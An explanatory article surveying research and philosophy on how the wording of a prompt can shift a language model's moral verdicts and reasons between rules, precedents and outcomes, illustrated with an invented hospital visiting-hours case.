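# How prompt wording moves language models between citing rules or precedents and weighing outcomes

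## Two ways to justify a verdict, and what it means to switch between them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People also use these models to decide cases, such as whether a forum post breaks the rules, whether a claim qualifies for payment, or who was at fault in a quarrel. The model's decision, or verdict, usually comes with a reason. That reason may be a rule that covers the case or an earlier decision about a similar one, or it may be the expected consequences of each possible decision. The wording of the prompt, the text a user gives the model, may influence which kind of reason appears, and the verdict may change with it.

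### The ward after 8 pm

In an invented case, a hospital ward bars visitors after 8 pm. A daughter arrives at 9 pm to see her dying father. Last month, the ward turned away a similar visitor. Suppose three prompts give these facts in the same words and differ only in the question at the end. The answers quoted here are also invented.

The neutral prompt ends with "Should the nurse let her in?" A plausible answer is "Yes. The rule protects patients' rest, but her father may not live until morning, and a quiet visit would disturb few people."

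The rule prompt ends with "How do the ward's rule and past practice apply here, and should the nurse let her in?" A plausible answer is now "No. Visiting ends at 8 pm, the rule has no exceptions, and the ward turned away a similar visitor last month."

The outcome prompt ends with "What would happen to everyone affected, and should the nurse let her in?" A plausible answer is "Yes. Otherwise she would lose her last chance to see him, and her visit would mean just a few minutes of noise for the other patients."

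The closing question is the cue, the part of the prompt that experimenters add or change to see whether the answer changes. Matched prompts describe the same case and differ only in the cue. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) built pairs of this kind from existing collections of moral scenarios. One question in each pair began by stating a rule, and the other was "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" The rule often appears only in the rule question, so the two prompts differ slightly in information as well as emphasis. The ward prompts avoid this by stating the rule every time. Shi also wrote ten pairs by hand in which the rule question and the outcome question have opposite correct answers, and the ward case, read strictly, is of that type.

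The neutral prompt leaves the model to decide what kind of consideration counts. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between risky options, attributes some unstable results to a prompt that left open whether to maximise a quantity or to hold back for unstated reasons of safety or duty.

### Rules, precedents and outcomes

A rule-based justification cites a rule, duty or policy that covers the case. A precedent-based justification cites an earlier decision in a similar case. An outcome-based justification cites the good or bad effects of each option. An answer's mode is the kind of justification it uses most.

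The word "dominates" is needed because answers mix the two modes. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models work through 1,200 scenarios in four reasoning steps, while another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks at every step. The leading framework, the one with the most points, changed in 55 to 58% of moves from one step to the next and stayed the same throughout only 16 to 18% of answers. It averaged under 30 points per step. Not all of this is movement between rules and outcomes, since the five frameworks include virtue ethics and two theories of agreement, and the instructions for the third step called for "multiple perspectives". Still, anyone who sorts answers into modes is often labeling them by a plurality rather than a majority.

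Rules and precedents work differently, although the ward's rule prompt puts them together. A rule has wording set in advance, and the nurse applies it by checking the facts against that wording: the daughter is a visitor, and it is past eight. A precedent is a decision about one case, and it applies to another only if the two are the same in the respects that matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, court judgments mostly lack the official wording that statutes have, and even when a court spells out its ruling, that exact formulation does not bind later courts. In the entry's example, a court held a manufacturer liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. That decision could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article for human use. Similarly, last month's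 refusal on the ward may have been about late visitors in general, or only about late visitors to patients who could wait until morning.

In a common-law system, a later court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. On one account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court may not distinguish a precedent in a way that implies it was wrongly decided. If last month's patient was recovering from a knee operation, the nurse can admit the daughter and still think the earlier refusal was correct. But if that patient was also dying, the father's condition doesn't distinguish the two cases, and admitting the daughter suggests that the refusal was wrong. It is unclear from the word "similar" whether the earlier patient was dying, so a model that cites last month's visitor has assumed something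 about that patient's condition.

Some legal philosophers hold that precedents lay down rules. Critics reply that a lower court with no power to overrule a higher one may still narrow its ruling by distinguishing the new case from the old, which would be a strange power if the ruling were a rule. We can read a model's answers without settling this dispute, because an argument from last month's visitor requires comparing two cases, unlike an argument from the 8 pm rule.

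These modes resemble two philosophical theories. Consequentialism judges actions by their consequences, and deontology judges them by whether they conform to moral rules and principles. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used these theories to sort the reasons that models gave in over 600 trolley problems, in which a runaway vehicle will hit one group or another. Among the sixteen kinds of reason they listed, saving the most lives counts as consequentialist, while appealing to the law or protecting the vulnerable counts as deontological.

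Such labels describe only what an answer cites. A nurse who points to the visiting hours may think that fixed hours let more patients sleep, which is an outcome-based defence of the rule. A deontologist could say that the duty to let a dying man see his daughter overrides the visiting hours. Precedent does not clearly belong to either deontology or consequentialism. Shi avoids the philosophical names for this reason, noting that a model whose internal activity differs between the two kinds of question has distinguished "two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

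### Why the same prompt can give different verdicts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model produces both the verdict and the reason this way. If the verdict comes first, the model writes the reason as a continuation of a text that already contains the verdict, which leaves open whether the reason had any part in producing it. Suppose the neutral ward prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Ten runs of the same prompt will then produce about seven admissions and three refusals.

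Verdicts can vary even when users set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and batching. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the server is.

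This matters most for hard cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three models 500 disputes from US appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, and ran each dispute twenty times per model at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 sided with each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposed answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. Those models are now old, and the researchers chose difficult questions, so the rates may not hold for current models or ordinary cases.

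A case is borderline if the model gives different verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two matched prompts. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter runs the same prompt again. A flip rate can't be interpreted without a noise floor, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a model always gives the same verdict on 80 of 100 cases, and the other 20 are borderline, each with a 0.7 chance of a "yes". Two runs of the same prompt disagree on a borderline case with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a rerun changes 20 × 0.42 = 8.4 verdicts on average, and the noise floor is 8.4%. If an experimenter adds a cue and counts 8 flips, that is no evidence that the cue had an effect, though 20 flips would be.

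Counting flips can also miss a real effect, so it helps to count how many verdicts move in each direction. Suppose the cue raises the chance of "yes" on each of the 20 borderline cases from 0.7 to 0.9 and leaves the other 80 cases alone. A run with the cue and a run without it then disagree on each borderline case with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. That makes 6.8 expected flips, fewer than rerunning produces, even though the expected number of "yes" verdicts among the 20 has risen from 14 to 18.

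Published figures need the same care. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, slightly below the average noise floor of 8.3%. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, well above the floor. Models differed: trivial edits flipped 8.2% of DeepSeek V3's verdicts, below its floor of 13.4%, but 7.3% of GPT-4.1's, above its floor of 3.9%. These comparisons may slightly understate the effect of trivial edits, because the floor counts every case on which three reruns were not unanimous, whereas the flip rate compares a single new verdict with the most common of the three. Flips were about twice as likely on cases where a model's verdicts varied a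 good deal between reruns as on cases where they hardly varied.

### When the reason moves, when the verdict moves, and when both do

Suppose a model given the rule prompt refuses and cites the 8 pm rule. The table gives invented examples of how it might then answer the outcome prompt.

| | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Mode stays the same** | "No. Visiting ends at 8 pm." | "Yes. The hospital has a duty to let families be with the dying." |
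| **Mode changes** | "No. Late visits wake patients who need to sleep." | "Yes. She would lose her last chance to see him, and the others lose very little." |

The issue here is whether a different closing question changes both the kind of reason the model gives and the decision the daughter gets. Whether such a change would be a fault or a proper answer to a different question is a separate issue.

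Many experiments cannot detect such a switch because they record only the verdict or only the reason. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues, such as a sentence giving the user's own preference, to matched prompts. Choice rates moved by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 points when they reran the prompts without a cue. This is good evidence that cues change choices, but the study's main measure does not include the kind of reason given. Samway and colleagues' main score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, regardless of the model's verdict.

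A reader also can't safely infer from a verdict whether the model reached it by applying a rule or by weighing outcomes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses dilemmas in which one action follows a moral rule and the other does the most good on a simple count of costs and benefits. A model that picks the first action has picked what the rule requires, but it may have done so because of the outcomes.

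In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) recorded both the models' verdicts and the labels they chose for their own ethical frameworks. Five models judged 100 scenarios with extended reasoning off and then on, each time choosing a label from a list of six. In all five models, the label changed more often than the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 1% of scenarios and its label on 9%. The figures were 6% and 11% for GPT-5.5, and 8% and 19% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording stayed fixed, so these results don't directly measure the effect of cues.

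We can't tell from these separate totals how often the verdict and the label both changed on the same scenario. For GPT-5.5, it could be anywhere from none to six of the 100 scenarios. The totals are also noisy. When Madur ran the same setting three times, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, and the label varied on 4 to 22. The comparison between settings uses the majority result of three runs, which removes some of this noise, but the label changes of 9 to 19% are still no larger than rerunning alone can produce.

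## When a changed verdict is incoherent and when it is a proper response

A model that refuses the daughter under the rule prompt and admits her under the outcome prompt may have contradicted itself, or it may have correctly answered two different questions. Psychologists and philosophers argued over the human version of this problem long before language models existed. Their arguments apply fairly well to models, though each covers fewer cases than it first seems to.

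### The case for calling it incoherent

One of the least controversial ideas in decision theory is that a choice shouldn't depend on how the options are described. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this requirement invariance in their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. If a person would recognise on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, they should make the same choice under both, even if they don't stop to reflect.

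People often violate it. In one example from the paper, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients survive the treatment, but only 22 are alive after five years. Of the respondents who saw these survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the corresponding numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

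*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports a larger swing in answers to a problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the options mentioned lives saved, 72% of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options mentioned deaths, the same certain option was worded as "400 people will die", and only 22% chose it. Respondents who saw that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled. They still felt drawn to both answers but also wanted to be consistent.

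Such inconsistency can leave people worse off by their own standards. In another problem, respondents made two choices at once, and 73% took both a sure gain of $240 and a gamble with a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Combined, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either outcome. When other respondents saw the two combinations added up, all of them chose the better one.

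On the ward, the inconsistency harms someone else. Suppose the hospital lets a model decide on late visits, and its verdict depends on whether the closing question asks about the rule or the outcome. A nurse who wants a quiet night can type the rule prompt, and a nurse who feels sorry for the daughter can type the outcome prompt. Each gets the desired verdict with a respectable reason, and the decision looks like the model's even though the nurse made it.

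If a verdict depends on wording, like cases can also get different verdicts. Two daughters with dying fathers could arrive on the same evening and get different answers because their nurses phrased the question differently. A court that departs from a similar earlier case has to point to a difference in the facts, and a nurse's phrasing is not a fact about either daughter. Random variation between runs is unfair in the same way, but it is harder to exploit.

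One remedy would be to translate every case into a standard form before judging it. Kahneman and Tversky considered this for human choices and found the advice easier to give than to follow, partly because someone has to pick the standard form. A health official, for example, could compare programmes by total deaths, by deaths from all diseases, or by deaths from the one disease under study. A standard form for the ward would raise the same difficulty, since a template that opens with the rule may lead to different verdicts from one that opens with the people affected.

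### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that this case relies on an incomplete idea of equivalence. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that one is true whenever the other is, and a listener can still learn different things from them. Invariance applies only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

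McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) explain in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" rather than "half full" if it used to be full, so the phrase is evidence about the cup's past. Wording can also reveal a speaker's evaluation. In one experiment, participants playing supervisors gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then described a strong or a weak team to other participants and asked them to report its record. These participants were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. The supervisors who responded to the wording were therefore using a cue that usually carries information.

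A similar defence applies to a model. Someone who asks how the ward's rule applies may have to follow it without exceptions, while someone who asks what would happen to everyone affected may have more discretion. A model could have learned such regularities from human writing, and they would give it a reason to answer the two people differently. In an experiment the researcher picks the cue, so the inference is mistaken, but the prompt may not reveal that.

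This defence needs more than the possibility of leakage. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a wording must also justify the listener's response to it. As far as they know, nobody has established this for choices like the disease problem, although a 2008 paper by Sher and McKenzie reports some suggestive findings. In that problem, the safe option and the gamble get the same kind of wording, so an explanation would have to show how that wording favours one over the other. Likewise, an outcome question may suggest that the nurse has discretion, but this alone is no reason to use that discretion in the daughter's favour. If her brother wrote the prompt, its wording may show little except what he wants.

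Leakage explains even less about purely formal changes. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A listener could probably infer nothing relevant from the new labels.

Researchers also disagree about whether people want to obey invariance. Kahneman and Tversky said that they do, but gave no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Frisch in which 31% to 53% of people who showed a framing effect did not think they should have answered both versions alike. In one of their own experiments, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently when it was labeled "85% lean" than when it was labeled "15% fat". Seeing the two descriptions side by side led 15% of participants to change their ratings, and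 reading arguments for and against invariance led only 2% to do so.

Kahneman eventually proposed a more lenient requirement: the decision maker considers both versions and judges whether the difference between them justifies different choices. This is awkward to apply to a language model because, if a researcher asks it whether two prompts differ in a way that matters, its answer may also depend on wording. The people affected by the verdicts seem better placed to judge whether the difference matters.

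### When values are unsettled

Invariance also assumes that one of the options is best, or that they are exactly tied. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a reasonable person's values are often too imprecise for that. One of their numerical examples fits the ward. Suppose the nurse thinks a proper goodbye matters *w* times as much as quiet, where *w* is between 2 and 3, and has never needed to be more exact. An hour's visit scores 5 for the goodbye and 5 for quiet, which totals 5*w* + 5. A twenty-minute visit scores 4 and 7.5, which totals 4*w* + 7.5. The hour is better if *w* is above 2.5 and the shorter visit is better if *w* is below 2.5, but the nurse's values are too imprecise to determine which. If one wording leads the nurse to allow an hour and another leads to twenty minutes, neither choice is an error.

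Several such choices in a row can leave the ward with a worse option than the one it started with. Suppose a third option is an hour's visit with the door left open, which scores 5 for the goodbye and 4.8 for quiet. It is worse than the hour with the door closed whatever *w* is. But it is better than the twenty-minute visit if *w* is above 2.7 and worse if *w* is below 2.7, so the nurse can't rank those two either. A series of reworded questions could then move the decision from the hour with the door closed to twenty minutes, and from there to the hour with the door open, even though each step is permissible.

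To avoid this, someone with unsettled values has to take earlier choices into account. McKenzie and colleagues note that the theory of arbitrary choice they rely on requires some dependence on history. In a court, precedent provides that dependence. A model that receives each prompt in a new conversation has no record of its earlier choices unless someone provides one.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that when values conflict outright, it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same thing. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon can get a wind for his fleet only by sacrificing his daughter. He prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships, and failing his ships to murdering his daughter, but following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be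 rational because each description highlights reasons that the other makes less prominent, and a person facing a hard decision should take all of them into account.

Refusing the daughter can also be described in two ways, as keeping the ward quiet for sick people or as turning a woman away from her father's deathbed. If a model considered both descriptions and remained torn, Bermúdez's argument would support it. But the argument is about people who know that both descriptions fit, so it doesn't support a model that sees a different one in each conversation. Bermúdez treats the classic laboratory effects separately for much the same reason, because participants usually failed to notice that the two versions were equivalent. Agamemnon also has to choose eventually, and being rationally torn does not justify letting his choice depend on who spoke to him last.

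### Reasons for a rule and reasons under it

John Rawls's essay "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) suggests that some apparent switching between rules and outcomes involves no conflict. In his example, a son asks why a man went to jail yesterday, and his father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail, the father may answer that it protects good people from bad people. The first answer appeals to a rule and the second to an outcome, but they are compatible because one justifies an act within a practice and the other justifies having the practice. Rawls assigns the first question to a judge, who applies the law to what someone did, and the second to a legislator, who considers the future effects of having that law.

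On the ward, "visiting ends at 8 pm" explains why the nurse turned someone away, and "patients need to sleep" explains why visiting ends at 8 pm. A model can properly switch from the first reason to the second when the question changes from why the visitor was turned away to why the policy exists. But Rawls's distinction doesn't make it consistent to refuse the daughter because of the rule in one answer and admit her because of the effects in another, since both answers are about the same act.

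Rawls compares someone who sets aside a practice for the sake of the outcome to a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, which we would take as a joke. Whether visiting hours are that strict depends on the hospital. Rawls accepts that some rules are rules of thumb, which people may set aside when they fit a case badly. If the hospital expects nurses to make exceptions for dying patients, weighing the daughter's loss is part of applying the rule.

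In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare describes how one person can use both kinds of reasoning. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles. At the critical level, they choose those principles for their consequences, and they return to this level when principles conflict or a case is too unusual for them. So Hare allows movement between rules and outcomes, but only when something about the case prompts it. The father's condition may well be enough to prompt it, and that condition is the same in all three ward prompts.

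Even if the user explicitly asks for critical thinking, the model isn't entitled to both verdicts, because for Hare the conclusion of sound critical thinking overrides the intuitive one. Hare also warned that people who think critically under pressure tend to reason their way to whatever suits them, which is a good reason to be wary when the person asking for an exception also wrote the prompt.

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen described a related contrast in *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989) and later work. Under a logic of consequences, people ask which option would best serve their aims. Under a logic of appropriateness, they ask what kind of situation they are in, who they are, and what someone like them does in such a situation. A night nurse and a hospital director will answer these questions differently, so a model told to answer as one or the other should probably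 reason differently too. However, March and Olsen were mainly explaining how people in institutions behave. Their account helps explain why an answer depends on a role, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, and it hardly applies when the role stays the same and only the phrasing changes.

### Four classes of cue

Since these replies fit different changes to a prompt, an experimenter needs to sort the changes before treating flips as a sign of incoherence.

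| Class of cue | Example on the ward | What may happen to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rewording | "Should the nurse let her in?" becomes "Should the nurse allow her in?" | It should stay the same |
| Changed question | "Does the ward's rule allow the visit?" becomes "Going only by the effects, is it better to let her in?" | It may change, because the answers are about different things |
| Changed role or authority | "You are the night nurse and cannot make exceptions" becomes "You are the doctor in charge and can" | It may change if the new role has different powers or duties |
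| New relevant facts | The daughter has a contagious infection, and her father shares a room | It may change, and sometimes it must |

A verdict has to stay the same, allowing for the noise floor, only when the new prompt changes just the wording or an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed in their stories. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether the moral features a model picks out stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter morally. This test is practical because nobody has to decide first which answer is correct.

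It is hard to tell which rewordings are empty because of leakage, where the choice of wording itself conveys information. "Should the nurse let her in?" and "Should the nurse make an exception for her?" concern the same act, but the second wording suggests that exceptions are possible. An experimenter who calls a rewording empty should be able to explain why a sensible listener would learn nothing from it.

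Assigning the model a role can change which decisions it may make, as when the prompt says it is the doctor in charge. Telling it that it is a wise and experienced judge changes nobody's powers, so this is close to empty rewording. If a user adds "I would let her in", the remark matters when the user has authority over visits or the model is acting on the user's behalf. Otherwise, it is hard to see why it should count.

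When a prompt adds relevant facts, the mistake is often to leave the verdict unchanged. A model that admits the daughter with or without the infection is consistent, but it overlooks a risk to the other patients. A low flip rate is therefore a good sign only when the changes in the prompt have no bearing on the right verdict.

Changed questions cause the most confusion. "The rule forbids the visit" and "the effects favour the visit" can both be true, because each is a conditional verdict, which applies one standard and leaves open whether that standard should decide the matter. "It is wrong to let her in" and "it is fine to let her in" are unconditional, and they can't both be true of the same visit.

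Moving from a conditional verdict to an unconditional one requires a further assumption. A rule against the visit makes it wrong only if whatever the rule forbids is wrong, and effects that favour the visit make it fine only if whatever the effects favour is fine. These assumptions contradict each other when the rule forbids a visit that the effects favour, because together they make it both wrong and fine. A model that outputs "it is wrong" after a question about the rule and "it is fine" after a question about the effects has in effect used a different assumption in each conversation.

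By this standard, the model's answers to the ward prompts in the opening example do show a fault. The rule prompt and the outcome prompt both end by asking whether the nurse should let the daughter in, which is most naturally read as an unconditional question. The model can properly answer the first halves of the prompts differently, but its final "no" and "yes" cannot both be right.

Other wordings are harder to classify, such as Shi's outcome questions, which open with the word "considering". This could mean "going only by", so that the answer is conditional and a changed verdict is proper. Shi's handwritten pairs with opposite correct answers need something like that reading. But "considering" could also mean "bearing in mind", which would make this the neutral question with a reminder added. If the reminder changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts needs correcting. The model may have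 failed to account for the effects when it answered the neutral prompt, or it may now give them too much weight.

A model can prevent much of this confusion by stating which kind of verdict it is giving. It might answer, "The rule forbids the visit. Going only by the effects, I would allow it. Overall, I think the nurse should let her in." The order of the first two sentences can depend on what the user asked, but the overall verdict should stay the same.

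### Steerability and the lack of a settled view

Haas and co-authors reached a similar position in a February 2026 *Nature* article on how to show that a model is morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the article distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week is irrelevant. The article proposes tests in which researchers vary both kinds of detail in the same question. A competent model's answer should take account of the party but not the day.

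The article also warns about brittleness. In one of its examples, a plain case of empty rewording, models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple-choice or open-ended. This standard is stricter than invariance alone, since a model whose verdicts never changed would also fail it. The standard doesn't settle whether an instruction to apply a particular ethical framework is a relevant consideration.

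Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that a changed verdict can be a proper response. In their view, most complicated moral problems have no single correct verdict, because reasonable people disagree about them. A model should avoid unreasonable verdicts, and within those limits the users or community it acts for should be able to steer it. For example, a hospice and an intensive care unit might reasonably want different weight given to family visits. Evaluators have largely neglected this ability. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that 13 tested whether models could be steered, while 28 tested whether their judgments were consistent.

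A model that can argue from any framework may have no view of its own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which looks for competence in the structure of a model's judgments, adopts Haas and co-authors' concern that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

Sources describe the challenge that Haas and co-authors call pluralism in two ways. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures and domains, which seems to call for flexible models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as models' ability to answer from several incompatible perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, which makes flexibility sound like the problem.

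Good arguments don't remove the worry. The legal expert who read the opposing answers collected by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis on either side. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) acknowledges that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from justificatory rhetoric. It proposes challenging the individual steps of a model's argument, with the expectation that an imitation will fail under questioning. This may well catch weak arguments, but I am less confident that it would catch a model that can defend either verdict competently, which is close to what steerability requires.

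Snoswell and colleagues partly explain when a changed verdict is incoherent. They want models to be both steerable and consistent across morally similar situations, and they hold that a justification is valuable only if the model would treat the same consideration as equally binding in other similar cases. The framework can then vary, but within it the same reasons must apply to similar cases. If a father's last night is reason enough to admit a daughter at 9 pm, it is also reason enough to admit a son the next evening.

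Someone could still choose a new framework for every case and so justify any verdict. It therefore matters who may choose the framework, and when. A nurse who chooses it at 9 pm, with the daughter waiting at the door, is just choosing the verdict. The choice also affects the patients trying to sleep, who don't write the prompt. If the hospital chooses a framework in advance for all visitors, those patients and their families can read the policy and dispute it.

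## Experiments that change the wording of moral dilemmas

Most experiments on wording use vignettes, which are short cases that end with a question. An ideal vignette experiment on switching between rules and outcomes would keep the facts of each case fixed, point to the rule in one prompt and to the effects in another, and record both the verdict and the reason. Shi's paired questions come close to that design. The experiments on language models in this section instead change a word in a sentence, the facts of the case, the wording of the question, the answer format, or the pressure on the model to pick a side. Only the experiment on outcome clauses is designed to move models from rules to outcomes, by adding to the case.

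### Which rule comes to mind

In the standard trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept pulling the lever but reject the push. In *Should I Save or Should I Not Kill?*, Broeders, van den Bos and colleagues (2011) argued that people's judgment of the push depends partly on which moral rule comes to mind most easily. Participants were more willing to accept the push when the researchers had made the rule about saving lives easier to bring to mind than when they had done the same for the rule against killing.

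The dilemma stayed the same, so this is good evidence that attention affects verdicts. It is weaker evidence of a switch between applying rules and weighing outcomes, because a person can apply "save lives" as mechanically as "do not kill", even though it names an outcome. Similarly, if a model's verdict changes after a prompt reminds it of a principle, the model may have weighed outcomes or only applied the principle as a rule.

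In *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), people agreed more readily with an action when the wording mentioned saving people than when it mentioned killing them, much as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. A model whose verdicts change with the wording may therefore be no less consistent than a person. Testing this requires giving models and people the same cases, which two of the studies below do on a small scale.

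### Adding "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how much words like "must" affect language models' judgments about obligation. They took sentences about everyday life, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and wrote versions containing "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They then asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it concerns obligation.

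Adding words such as "must" or "have to" to everyday sentences raised the share that GPT-4o called obligations from 2% to 98%. For four of the other five models in the main comparison, the share rose from at most 4% to between 86% and 96%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from zero to 54%. "Must" had the largest average effect and "have to" the smallest. Negative versions such as "must not" had about the same effect as positive ones.

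A second set of sentences described people doing what their role requires, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. GPT-4o labeled only 6% of these sentences as obligations without the added words and 99% with them. Its answers apparently depended on the added words and hardly at all on the duty described.

People also respond to the word "must", but less sharply than GPT-4o. Park and colleagues asked 100 participants to rate out of 5 how clearly a sentence implied an obligation. Adding "must" raised the average from 1.90 to 3.33 for everyday sentences and from 3.11 to 4.17 for sentences about roles. GPT-4o's scores for the everyday sentences rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The human increase may be somewhat inflated, since each participant rated five sentences both with and without "must" and could have guessed the purpose of the test.

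The models were asked whether a sentence expresses an obligation, not whether the action was right. Some of the supposed errors are debatable. A linguist might well call "I must play with the boy's cars" deontic, because that is the usual term for this use of "must", even though nobody has a serious duty to play with toy cars. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The remaining models still answered yes more often when the words were added.

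In another test, Park and colleagues wrote 110 cases in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, such as a family emergency on the day a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank. They asked models whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" changed the answers only slightly and in no consistent direction, even though the word had a large effect on how models labeled sentences.

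Whether using "must" changes the meaning of a dilemma depends on who wrote the word. In a hospital's policy, it may distinguish a binding rule from a custom, and a model's answer should reflect that, but a nurse describing the policy may use it only to express a feeling about visitors.

The researchers also tried to weaken the effect without retraining the models. They put worked examples in the prompt, some labeled as obligations ("Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory") and others labeled as not obligations ("Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party"). One condition also asked for reasoning. With no examples, six models classified an average of 88% of the everyday sentences with added words as obligations. Two examples of each kind lowered this to 41%, and examples plus reasoning lowered it to 28%. The models still recognised about 95% of the sentences about roles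 as obligations, so they were not simply answering "no" to everything.

Giving GPT-4o one example of each kind cut its rate from 62% to 8%, and reasoning brought no further improvement. Reasoning did help Gemma 9B, lowering its rate from 36% to 12%. These figures are best compared only with one another, because the starting rates don't match those in the main experiment, where GPT-4o's rate was 98%. The examples also clarify what the researchers mean by an obligation, so part of the improvement may come from a clearer question.

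### Spelling out the benefit of breaking a rule

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked models to make choices in moral dilemmas. They started from an existing collection of difficult dilemmas, each with one action that breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each, and the researchers reviewed them by hand, which left 302 dilemmas.

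In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The outcome version adds that killing him "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In the relational version, the hostages are the reader's family.

The researchers gave every version to 22 models from six companies, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered each version sixty times, ten times for every combination of three question formats and two orders of the options. The proportion of answers that chose to break the rule is an estimate of the probability *p* that the model breaks it. For a case *x* and an added phrase *v*, the contextual preference shift is

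shift = *p*(breaks the rule | *x* with *v*) − *p*(breaks the rule | *x*)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 runs of the original case and in 24 of 60 runs with the outcome clause. The shift is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The model still refuses in most runs, so a flip rate based on majority choices would not count this shift, though it would count an equal shift from 0.45 to 0.55.

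In the original cases, 19 of the 22 models leaned toward keeping the rule. Adding a phrase moved nearly all of them toward breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The outcome clause had the largest average effect. Models that initially favored the rule more strongly moved about as far as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

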